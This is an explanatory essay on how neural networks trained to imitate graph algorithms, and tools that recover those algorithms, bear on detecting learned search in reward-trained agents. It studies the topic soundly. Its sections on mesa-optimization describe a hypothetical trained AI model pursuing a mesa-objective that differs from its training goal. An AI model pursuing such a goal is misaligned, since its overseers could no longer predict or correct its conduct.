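# What algorithm-imitating networks can tell us about learned search in outcome-trained agents

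## Networks that imitate algorithms, agents trained on outcomes, and the inference between them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights but do not choose the weights themselves, so a network may perform a task well by a method that its makers cannot state. Interpretability researchers try to work out the method from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on a given input. When they claim to have found a certain algorithm inside a network, they usually have no known correct answer to check the claim against.

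One way to get a known answer against which to check interpretability findings is to train a network on an algorithm that people already understand. Such a network, called an algorithm imitator, learns under supervision to reproduce the outputs of a textbook procedure such as breadth-first search, and often its intermediate steps. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) calls this line of work "a natural testbed" for interpretability. The networks that people most want to understand are trained differently. In outcome training, an agent that plays games or a language model rewarded for correct answers is scored on its results and gets no labels for the steps that led to them. Nobody knows beforehand whether an outcome-trained agent searches internally, comparing possible plans before it acts. The question here is how far the findings from imitators carry over to such agents.

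### Graph networks and two algorithms they imitate

Most imitators are graph neural networks. The input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, and the network keeps a vector of numbers for every node. It updates the vectors in rounds. In each round a node receives a message from each of its neighbours, pools the messages, and computes a new vector from its old one and the pooled message. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, write one round of this "message passing" as

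$$h_i = U\Big(z_i,\ \bigoplus_{j \to i} M(z_i, z_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of node $i$ at the start of the round, $h_i$ is its vector at the end, and $e_{ji}$ describes the edge from $j$ to $i$. $M$ and $U$ are learned functions, and $\bigoplus$ is a pooling operation that ignores order, such as a sum, maximum or minimum. The network uses the same $M$ and $U$ for every node, so after training on small graphs it can also run on large ones.

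Several classical graph algorithms have nearly the same form. Breadth-first search, in the version that Veličković and colleagues taught their networks, finds which nodes a traveller can reach from a source node $s$. Each node holds one bit, which starts at 1 for the source and 0 everywhere else:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i^{(t)} = 1 \text{ or } x_j^{(t)} = 1 \text{ for some neighbour } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

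The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from the source to each node. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity, and at each step a node keeps the smaller of its present value and the best offer from a neighbour:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(x_i^{(t)},\ \min_{j \to i}\big(x_j^{(t)} + e_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Each node other than the source also records a predecessor, the neighbour $j$ that minimises $x_j^{(t)} + e_{ji}$. Following the predecessors back to $s$ gives the path itself.

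A graph with three nodes is enough to show how both rules work. It has a source $s$, two other nodes $a$ and $b$, and edges $s$–$a$ of length 4, $s$–$b$ of length 1 and $b$–$a$ of length 2.

| After step | Reachable (s, a, b) | Distance (s, a, b) | Predecessor of a | Predecessor of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, ∞, ∞ | none | none |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | s | s |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 1 | b | s |

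Breadth-first search finishes after one step, since both $a$ and $b$ are neighbours of the source. Bellman-Ford takes two. After the first step it has found only the one-edge routes, so the distance to $a$ is 4. In the second step, the route through $b$ reduces this to $1 + 2 = 3$, and the predecessor of $a$ changes from $s$ to $b$. The reachability bit is 1 at exactly those nodes where the distance is finite, so a network that computes the distances also determines which nodes are reachable.

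Bellman-Ford fits message passing closely. If $M$ learns to add the edge length to the sender's distance, the pooling operation is a minimum, and $U$ keeps the smaller of the old and new values, then one round of the network is one step of Bellman-Ford. For this reason, He and colleagues gave their network minimum pooling. Veličković and colleagues used a maximum, which is equivalent once the signs are flipped. On graphs of 100 nodes, five times the training size, their network predicted the correct predecessor 90.91% of the time, averaged over steps, against 44.24% for a version that averaged its messages. People who build imitators thus pick an architecture to suit the algorithm, which nobody can do deliberately for an agent whose algorithm is unknown.

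### Encoders, processors and the CLRS-30 benchmark

Message passing is one part of a larger design called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the current inputs and the network's state from the previous step into the vectors $z_i$. A processor, which is the graph network itself, runs one round of messages. A decoder reads predictions off the resulting vectors, and a small termination network estimates whether the algorithm has finished. If it has not, the cycle repeats, with some of the predictions fed back in as inputs. Veličković and colleagues used simple linear maps for the encoder and decoder so that the processor had to do most of the computing, and they used one processor for both breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford.

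The networks were trained to match every step of the algorithm. In the three-node example, the label for $a$ after the first step is distance 4 with predecessor $s$, even though the second step changes both. Training would therefore penalize a network that gave the correct final distance of 3 after the first step.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to a standard set of tasks, CLRS-30, named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* is its source. Its 30 algorithms, chosen from 94 candidate algorithms and data structures, include sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graph, string and geometry procedures. It leaves out problems for which nobody can reliably generate correct answers at large sizes, and tasks whose final output is a number. The benchmark represents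 every task as a graph, even where the textbook has none. In sorting, for example, each element of the list is a node. In the standard setting, networks train on 1,000 runs of an algorithm over inputs of 16 nodes and are then tested on inputs of 64 nodes.

Each run comes with its input, its output and a sequence of hints, called a trace. A hint is a label giving the state of the algorithm at one intermediate step. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) gives the left and right pointers of quicksort as an example. At every round, a hint decoder predicts the current hint, the training loss measures the error, and the prediction becomes an input to the next round. During training, the true hint can replace the predicted one, which is called teacher forcing. The original CLRS-30 baselines did this with probability one half.

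Insertion sort and quicksort return the same list from the same input, so input-output pairs alone cannot show which of them a network was meant to imitate. Hints can, because they trace the algorithm's intermediate steps. Even so, networks trained on hints usually deviate from the reference algorithm in small ways, so the hints show the intended procedure, which may not be exactly the one the network follows.

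### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with the next observation. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\big],$$

in the simplest methods by letting the agent play many episodes and making the actions that preceded high returns more probable. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the example of a maze in which the agent gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. That is the whole of the supervision. Training a language model on whether its final answer is correct works in the same way, with the text as the sequence of actions.

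The three-node graph can also serve as a maze. Suppose an agent starts at $s$, has to reach $a$, and loses one point per unit of distance. The direct edge gives a return of −4 and the detour through $b$ gives −3, so training favours the detour, but it provides no labels for the distance of $b$ or for the route not taken. The trained network might compare the two routes every time it runs, or it might have stored the response "from $s$, go to $b$". Both networks would earn the same return on this graph. If training used a new graph in every episode, the stored response would fail and the agent would need something more general, but the reward would not require it to be Bellman-Ford.

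### Search, and control without search

Search means generating candidate plans or states, evaluating them, and choosing by the evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. Training is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. In the maze, if every door during training is red, an agent could learn to search for routes to red things, and the mismatch would appear only when it met a blue door.

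On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Evan Hubinger defended this choice of definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), arguing that it is hard to say how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

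Under a strict reading of the definition, the name "breadth-first search" is slightly misleading, because the rule that the imitators learn spreads a bit from node to node and never scores a candidate against an objective. Bellman-Ford comes closer to search, since each node compares the available routes and keeps the shortest, though it never compares complete plans. Success on these two algorithms shows that a tool can find graph algorithms, but finding a planner that weighs courses of action is a related and probably harder task.

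Researchers also disagree about whether search is the right thing to look for. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process gets only one path through the world and must steer as it goes, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. One can contain the other. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it chooses its moves by running a selection process internally. Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization. Demski thinks this restriction "isn't obviously right", because a powerful controller might do harm without ever enumerating a plan. In later discussion, the two cases became known as mesa-search and mesa-control.

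*ASoT consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* makes the same point with a better example. The Go program AlphaGo combined a policy network, which proposes moves, with an explicit tree search. Without the tree search, the policy network still steers games towards wins against an opponent trying to prevent them. In principle, a collection of heuristics or even a giant lookup table could do the same. On this view, a wrong goal is dangerous when a system pursues it competently, by whatever means. Search still has a special place in the post's argument because it is simpler to encode than a large collection of heuristics, so training that favours simple solutions may favour it, and because a searcher may stay competent in unfamiliar situations where heuristics fail. A commenter there adds that explicit search should be easier to detect, since it ought to leave an identifiable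 part of the network that evaluates states, while the goal of a collection of heuristics might become visible only after somebody had studied large parts of the network together with its environment.

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it has learned a search algorithm. The discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* concerned agents trained on bandit problems, in which several levers pay out at unknown rates. These agents first try the levers and then stick with the best one, which some readers took as a sign of mesa-optimization. One commenter replied that any good policy for the task has to depend on what it has observed so far, and that the result was "~zero evidence" that the weights encode a search algorithm. This seems right, because an agent that keeps a running tally for each lever would behave in the same way.

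### Tools for looking inside

Researchers therefore turn to the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some variable from them. If a probe can read the current distance of $b$ from the vector at node $b$, the information is present there, although the network may make no use of it. (The CLRS-30 papers use "probe" for something else, a recorded feature of the data.)

Ablation means removing a component, or setting its output to zero or to an average, and measuring how the network's answers change. In a network that really runs Bellman-Ford on the three-node graph, deleting the message from $b$ to $a$ in the second round should change the answer for $a$ from 3 back to 4.

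Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from a run on another input. Suppose the second input has a $b$–$a$ edge of length 1, so that $b$ sends $a$ a distance of 2. Copying that message into the original run should change the answer for $a$ to 2. Interchange interventions are activation patches whose expected result a researcher derives beforehand from a stated algorithm. He et al. use "activation patching" for a procedure closer to ablation, which removes a single connection and measures how much the output changes.

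### The inference

With these tools, the case for studying imitators can be put as an argument.

1. On networks whose algorithm researchers know, the tool finds the right algorithm.
2. An outcome-trained agent resembles those networks in the respects on which the tool's success depended.
3. So the tool's verdict on the agent can be trusted.

The first premise already has some evidence behind it. He et al. trained a small network to compute shortest paths under conditions for which earlier theoretical work had predicted a minimal Bellman-Ford circuit of ten parameters. Their method found that circuit among 18,240 connections. This success is half of the evidence the premise needs, because a method that reported Bellman-Ford in every network would also have passed this test. The method must also be shown not to report the algorithm in networks that lack it.

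The second premise is the one in doubt. It is hard to identify "the respects on which the tool's success depended", because a tool may succeed for reasons its users have not noticed. It may have worked because the architecture suited the algorithm, because the hints forced the distances into a form that a simple decoder could read, or because the researchers knew which ten parameters to expect.

Three separate lessons from networks that imitate algorithms have to hold for outcome-trained agents too. The first concerns whether anyone can recover the algorithm from the weights and activations. The second concerns where and in what form a network stores a variable such as the distance to $b$. The network might store it in one neuron, along a direction in the activations or across many positions, and a probe built for the wrong format can miss it.

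A claim that a network runs an algorithm can be wrong because the network uses a shortcut, a computation that gives the right answers on the test data without following the algorithm. For example, a network that marks a node reachable whenever its distance is finite will give the same answers as breadth-first search on every graph without running breadth-first search. If the network was trained to imitate an algorithm, a researcher can catch the shortcut by checking whether the algorithm's recorded steps are missing. Researchers have no record of intended steps for an agent trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

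## What step-by-step supervision fixes and what it leaves open

A researcher who has an algorithm's trace can check an imitating network against it step by step. But the training loss does not guarantee that a network trained on the trace computes in the way the trace describes, and when researchers removed the traces from training, accuracy often stayed the same or rose. These experiments are relevant to outcome-trained agents because they show what happens to a network when it gets less supervision, although they did not train networks with reward.

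### The hint loss

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, add an output loss to a hint loss. For a run with $T$ steps and $K$ kinds of hint, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{out}}(\hat{y}, y) + \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k\big(\hat{q}_k^{(t)},\ q_k^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the algorithm's output, $q_k^{(t)}$ is the true value of hint $k$ at step $t$, and hats mark the network's predictions. The factor $1/TK$ turns the sum over steps into an average, so longer traces don't get more weight relative to the output.

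The form of $\ell_k$ depends on the kind of hint. In CLRS-30, Veličković and colleagues recommend squared error for numbers, such as distances, and cross-entropy for choices, such as which node is the predecessor. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct choice. On the three-node graph, the correct predecessor of $a$ after the first step of Bellman-Ford is $s$. If the network gives $s$ a probability of 0.8, its loss on that label is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If it already favours $b$, which is the right final answer, and gives $s$ only 0.1, its loss is 2.30.

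Teacher forcing supplies true hints during training, which keeps an error at one step from spoiling all the later ones. The first CLRS-30 networks needed it because numerical hints have no upper limit, and without it the loss tended to keep growing along a run. But there are no true hints at test time, so a network trained this way has had too little training on its own mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training in other ways, including capping the size of gradients, and then dropped teacher forcing. Restoring it made sorting much worse but improved simple string matching. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) also does not use teacher forcing.

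Dropping teacher forcing ties the hints less closely to the reference algorithm. The network then practises whole runs from states it has produced itself, instead of single steps from correct states. Ibarz and colleagues also feed back each predicted choice as a set of probabilities and let gradients flow through them, so an error at a late step can change what the network learns to predict at an early one. In principle, the difference between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 could carry forward information that the true hint does not contain.

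### What the loss leaves free

Jürß and colleagues give the usual reason for using hints, which is that predicting them may bring the network's reasoning closer to the algorithm. This is not guaranteed, because the hint loss depends on the processor only through the decoded predictions $\hat{q}_k^{(t)} = g_k(h^{(t)})$, where $h^{(t)}$ stands for the node vectors after round $t$ and $g_k$ for the decoder. Two processors whose vectors decode to the same predictions at every step have the same loss, however they computed those vectors.

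Step-by-step supervision can leave much of a network's internal state unconstrained. In the networks of Ibarz and colleagues, each node has a vector of 128 numbers. The decoder for a yes-or-no hint such as reachability is mainly linear, and a linear decoder computes one weighted sum of those numbers, so the vector can move in 127 independent directions without changing that prediction. The other decoders use some of those directions, but a simple algorithm has few hints, and the remaining directions could hold a second computation that no label describes.

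A network trained to produce hints may not use them to reach its answer. According to *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023), each hint contains everything needed to define the next step, so a processor could work from the hints alone. But the standard processor also receives its own vectors from the previous round, so it can pass information through those vectors and produce the hints as a by-product.

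Some of the computation may happen outside the processor. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) studied graph attention networks, which pool messages with learned weights. In the standard version, edge lengths affect the weights but not the content of the messages, so the processor has no obvious place to add up distances. One of the decoders, however, adds an edge term to a node term and takes a maximum, which is close to a step of Bellman-Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that trained networks either pass information about edge lengths through the attention weights or leave the addition to the decoder. When they gave the processor direct access to edge lengths, mean accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run barely improved.

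Guaranteeing that a network follows a particular process requires restricting the network as well. Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* restricts node and edge states to a fixed finite set. The resulting networks execute several algorithms perfectly and can be proved correct for any test data. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* proves a related result for a network whose architecture resembles the algorithm. If such a network minimises a loss with a sparsity penalty on its weights over a small set of shortest-path problems, it implements a fixed number of steps of Bellman-Ford.

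### Four training signals, from traces to reward

In reward training there is no correct value to compare a prediction with. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $R$ be the return of an episode. The basic policy-gradient update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

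The return $R$ appears only as a weight on the log-probabilities of the actions the agent took. Practitioners usually subtract an average return from $R$, which makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. In the three-node maze, an agent that tries both routes equally often has an average return of −3.5. The detour then gets a weight of +0.5 and the direct edge −0.5. The update therefore makes "from $s$, go to $b$" more likely, but it contains no term for the distance of $b$.

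Two other signals lie between traces and reward. One is the final answer, which leaves only $L_{\text{out}}$ in the loss above. The other is the behaviour of an expert. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) recasts graph algorithms as Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Such a process can be solved by trial and error, or by imitating an expert policy with the loss

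$$L_{\text{expert}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over states the expert visits, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the expert's. An expert's actions show what to do in each state, but not what the expert computed to choose them.

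The types of supervision can be roughly compared by counting the bits each supplies. For breadth-first search on 16 nodes over 4 steps, a full trace supplies 320 bits. Of these, 64 are reachability bits, one per node at each step. The other 256 come from the 64 predecessor labels, which take 4 bits each because they name one of 16 nodes. The final predecessors alone supply 64 bits, an expert who picks one node at each step supplies 16, and a report of success or failure supplies 1.

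| Signal | What it gives | What it leaves open | Upper bound per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | The state after every step | How the network gets from one state to the next | 320 bits |
| Final answers | The whole correct output | Every intermediate state | 64 bits |
| Expert actions | The right choice in each state the expert visits | The computation behind the choice | 16 bits |
| Reward | A score for the episode | Which actions earned it, and what others would have earned | 1 bit |

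These are upper bounds, and the first is very loose for breadth-first search. The final predecessors determine the whole trace, because the number of pointers from a node back to the source equals the number of steps the search took to reach it. The 320 bits of labels therefore contain at most 64 bits of information, all of which is also in the final answer. With Bellman-Ford, the trace can contain information that the final answer lacks. In the three-node example, only the trace shows that $s$ is the provisional predecessor of $a$ after the first step.

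The order of the two middle rows also depends on the task. A thousand moves demonstrated by an expert give more information than a final answer of yes or no. Reward can also take many values, and agents often play many episodes. An agent might well collect 320 bits over 320 episodes, but none of those bits would label an intermediate variable.

Even final answers may not be enough to identify the algorithm that produced them. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) points out that breadth-first and depth-first search give the same predecessors on every tree. In both searches, all nodes point back towards the root.

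### Accuracy with and without traces

In early experiments, Mahdavi and colleagues trained three types of graph network on all 30 algorithms of CLRS-30, and each type had a higher mean score without traces than with them. The largest gap was 60.0% without traces against 51.0% with them, and the smallest was 57.0% against 52.3%. If traces had taught the networks the algorithms, removing them should have lowered scores, especially on graphs larger than those in training.

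Saldyt and Kambhampati looked more closely at breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford, and depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before it backs up and tries another. The scores come from graphs larger than the training graphs.

| Algorithm | With traces: mean (best run) | Without traces: mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% (99.7%) | 98.7% (100%) |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% (92.2%) | 90.1% (91.8%) |
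| Depth-first search | 11.8% (21.0%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |

The traces seem to have made little difference to what the networks could achieve, since the best runs are nearly equal in all three rows. The means make traces look harmful, but the with-trace means for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford pool runs with and without regularization (a penalty on the weights), which lowers them.

The gap between breadth-first and depth-first search is far larger than any effect of traces. Depth-first traces are longer, because the search visits one node at a time, and they record more, including visiting times and a stack of unfinished nodes. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether either difference explains the gap. They rewrote the breadth-first traces to expand one neighbour at a time, and mean accuracy was still 92.9%. They then cut the depth-first traces down to predecessors and visited nodes, and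 accuracy stayed at 11.7%.

Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the failure arises because gradient descent learns parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. Specifically, they suggest it does best on algorithms in the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in very few steps. Breadth-first search is in this class, and computer scientists conjecture that depth-first search is not. Saldyt and Kambhampati call their hypothesis preliminary. But *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports perfect scores on depth-first search for two earlier graph networks and its own, all on graphs four times the training size. At least part of the failure must therefore come from the graph attention network or the way it was set up.

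FloydNet keeps a vector for every pair of nodes instead of every node, and Yu and colleagues trained it both with and without hints. With hints, it ran out of memory on nine of the 30 algorithms. On the other 21 the results were mixed:

| Algorithm | FloydNet with hints | FloydNet without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |
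| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

The comparison has a serious flaw, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Hint prediction uses so much memory that the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had between 32 and 80. The drop in binary search may therefore have as much to do with depth as with hints. Depth less easily explains the depth-first result, because there the shallower network scored higher. That result fits the idea that traces help most where the algorithm is sequential and a network would not easily find it alone. But on graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the training size, the version with hints scored 26.4% on depth-first search and the version without scored 60.6%.

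### Do trained networks follow the trace?

Accuracy is indirect evidence of how a network computes its answer, so Saldyt and Kambhampati also measured faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's internal process resembles the reference algorithm. They measured how accurately the network predicts the trace at each step and how well its attention weights match those the algorithm requires. In Bellman-Ford, for example, each node should attend to the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance.

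The networks predicted only the early steps of the trace well. Their attention weights only slightly resembled the algorithm's even at the start, and then diverged further. This happened even in breadth-first search, where almost all the final answers were correct. Across the trained networks, faithfulness and accuracy were not strongly related. Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that networks do not really use the traces as intended, either while they learn or when they run.

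Both measures can understate faithfulness. A network might track which nodes it has reached but decode that information badly when predicting the trace, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. The attention measure could also miss a network that runs Bellman-Ford with a different arrangement of attention weights. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence against the exact mechanism the researchers had in mind than against the algorithm.

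In another experiment, Saldyt and Kambhampati avoided this problem by writing the algorithms directly into the weights, so that the network executed them exactly. They then trained it further in the ordinary way. Average accuracy fell to a little over 80%, though some runs stayed at or near 100%, depending on the order of the training examples. So ordinary training does not reliably preserve the correct algorithm, even when the network starts with it.

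Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's 2023 experiments partly show what networks trained without traces do instead of following the textbook steps. They trained networks on insertion sort, which puts one element at a time into its place, and tested them on lists of 64 elements. After every round, they decoded each network's current answer and compared it with its final one. The network trained without traces settled almost all of its outputs in the first few rounds, having learned to sort the elements more or less in parallel.

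The network trained with hints kept some of the sequential order of insertion sort, but its intermediate pointers were poorly connected to its final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may have treated the trace as a separate task. This is evidence that the by-product problem occurs. A researcher who decoded the hints from this network would see something like insertion sort, and could easily conclude that insertion sort produced the answer when the network had reached it in another way.

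The improved training method without hints beat the standard method with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate method that uses hints, scored higher than the improved method on most of the tasks. The improved method scored 90.7% on all four sorting algorithms because they are the same task without hints.

### What to expect from reward

If the same pattern continues when the final answers are removed too, an outcome-trained agent should be less likely than an imitator to follow a textbook procedure step by step. Where the task allows, its computation may then run in parallel and settle early. If such an agent does search, it may well weigh many candidates at once rather than explore one branch, back up and try the next. A researcher who looked only for a plan that grows move by move could miss this kind of search. A high score would be weak evidence of the method used, since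 accuracy and faithfulness were barely related even with traces.

That is a reasonable guess, but these experiments test it only in part, because they compare just the first two rows of the table of signals. A network trained without traces still receives the correct answer for every node. Replacing those answers with a single score per episode is a much bigger change than removing the traces.

Designers also build parts of the algorithm into networks trained without hints. They choose how to encode the graph, and often the pooling operation. In the standard version without hints, they also take the number of rounds from the reference algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova attribute the spread in that version's sorting scores, from 68.5% to 81.3%, to the different step counts of the four sorting algorithms. An agent learning Sokoban from reward has no reference algorithm to take a step count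 from.

In reward training, the agent's actions also affect which states it learns from, whereas a graph network gets the same training graphs however badly it does. If the agent in the maze never tries the detour, it never receives the return of −3. The supervised comparison doesn't capture this effect of exploration, which could even favour search if the agent keeps arriving in unfamiliar states where stored responses fail.

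A better test would train the same architecture on the same graph problem with each of the four signals separately, then compare the internals of the resulting networks. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* provides a setting where a network can be trained on the same problem with either expert actions or reward. The reference algorithm would still be known, so researchers could apply both of Saldyt and Kambhampati's measures to a network trained on reward alone.

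## Recovering a known algorithm from trained weights

Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks mostly failed to follow their traces. Under tighter constraints, though, He et al. recovered a textbook algorithm, Bellman-Ford, directly from a trained network's weights. Their method, MINAR, searches a graph network for the few connections that its answers depend on. This is about as good as recovery gets, in large part because of how the network was built and trained.

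### Scoring connections and building a circuit

MINAR treats each weight in a network as a connection from one neuron to another. Testing the effect of deleting each connection would take 18,240 runs for the Bellman-Ford network, one per connection. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes derivatives.

It needs a corrupted copy of each graph, with the same nodes and edges but the wrong numbers. For Bellman-Ford, He and colleagues set every edge length to zero and swapped the starting distances, so that the source starts at 1,000 (their stand-in for infinity) and every other node at 0. In the three-node graph, the lengths 4, 1 and 2 all become 0, $s$ starts at 1,000, and $a$ and $b$ start at 0. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

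$$\text{EAP}_{(i,j)}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big)$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at node $v$ of the original graph $G$, and $z_i'^{\,v}$ is its activation on the corrupted graph $G'$. $V$ is the set of nodes, $\psi_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $\Phi_v$ is the network's answer at node $v$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two answers. Each term multiplies the change in the sending neuron by the sensitivity of the loss to the receiving neuron. If neuron $i$ goes from 4 to 0 at some node and the derivative there is 0.5, that node contributes −2. The formula averages over nodes because a graph network uses the same weights at every node.

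MINAR then averages each connection's estimated effect over many graphs and takes the absolute value, so a connection whose effects have opposite signs on different graphs can score close to zero. The derivative also gives only a linear estimate, which can be inaccurate when the network's response is nonlinear. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the derivative over 20 inputs spaced between the corrupted graph and the original, but it takes about 20 times as much computation.

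The highest-scoring connections might not form a subnetwork that can run. MINAR therefore takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score, and adds the whole path. It repeats this a chosen number of times, $K$. The result is always a subnetwork that can run, so researchers can test it alone and test the full network without it.

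### The Bellman-Ford circuit

The network has two rounds of message passing, one for each of two steps of Bellman-Ford. He and colleagues trained it on a few graphs of at most six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes. The labels gave each node's distance only after the second step, so the network was trained on final answers. However, some training graphs started partway through the algorithm, so the network saw intermediate distances as inputs.

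The test loss adds up $|1 - y_v/\Phi_v(G)|$ over the nodes within two steps of the source, where $y_v$ is the correct distance, and averages the total over graphs.

| Network | Connections | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 18,230 | about 21,870 |

The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. The exact size of the last figure means little, because the loss divides the correct distance by the prediction and so becomes very large when predictions are close to zero.

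Ten connections are few enough to follow by hand. In each round, two of them bring a neighbour's distance and the edge length into one neuron, which adds the two values. A third passes the sum on, the pooling operation keeps the smallest sum, and two more carry the result to the next round. Every node also has an edge of length zero to itself, so the pooling operation compares the node's current distance with the sums from its neighbours. In the second round on the three-node graph, $a$ receives $0 + 4$ from $s$, $1 + 2$ from $b$ and $4 + 0$ from itself, and keeps the smallest, 3.

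Training from four more random initializations produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons. A researcher who has found the algorithm in one network therefore knows what to look for in the next, but still has to find which neurons implement it.

Attribution patching was hardly needed, since ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. The only method that missed them scored each connection by the derivative of the loss with respect to its weight, and it needed 12 connections. By the end of training, the penalty on weights had already mostly isolated the circuit.

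The full network gave good answers on large graphs by about epoch 1,000 of 20,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the smallest working circuit that He and colleagues report still had 73 connections. That circuit had 31 connections at epoch 2,000, and the final ten worked by themselves only from about epoch 3,000. The circuit still needed the extra connections at the earlier epochs, so they weren't leftovers from a memorized solution. Stopping training when the test loss levelled off would have produced a network that behaved almost identically but was much harder to interpret.

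He and colleagues also trained a version without the zero-length edges. Minimum pooling then ignores a node's own distance, so the update function has to learn the comparison itself. The circuit grew to 17 connections, and by reading the weights they found that part of it computes

$$\min\{x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}\} = x_{\text{nbr}} - \max\{0,\ x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}}\}$$

where $x_{\text{nbr}}$ is the best offer from a neighbour and $x_{\text{self}}$ is the node's own distance. With an offer of 5 and a present distance of 4, the formula gives $5 - 1 = 4$. This is more impressive than the ten-connection result in one respect, because the ten-parameter prediction did not cover this mechanism. The researchers still knew that the network had to compute a minimum somewhere. The final circuit also took far longer to appear, until around epoch 18,000.

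### Why a small Bellman-Ford circuit was there to find

The prediction of ten parameters comes from a theorem that Robert Nerem, Samantha Chen and colleagues proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. It concerns networks with minimum pooling and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{v}\big|x_v - h_v\big| + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

The sum runs over the $M$ nodes in the training graphs that have a finite starting distance, $x_v$ is the correct distance after $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford (here $K$ counts steps), and $h_v$ is the network's output. The penalty $\|\theta\|_0$ counts the parameters that are not zero, and $\eta$ is the price of each one. If the network has $L$ rounds and its learned functions have $m$ layers each, the smallest number of parameters that can run $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford is

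$$N = mL + mK + K$$

With all three equal to 2, as in He and colleagues' network, $N = 10$.

The theorem requires the training set to include certain small graphs, and it requires $0 < \varepsilon < \eta < 1/(2MN)$. If the loss is then within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, the network's output on any graph, of any size, lies between $1 - M\varepsilon$ and $1 + M\varepsilon$ times the Bellman-Ford distance. (The edge lengths must add up to less than the number that stands for infinity.)

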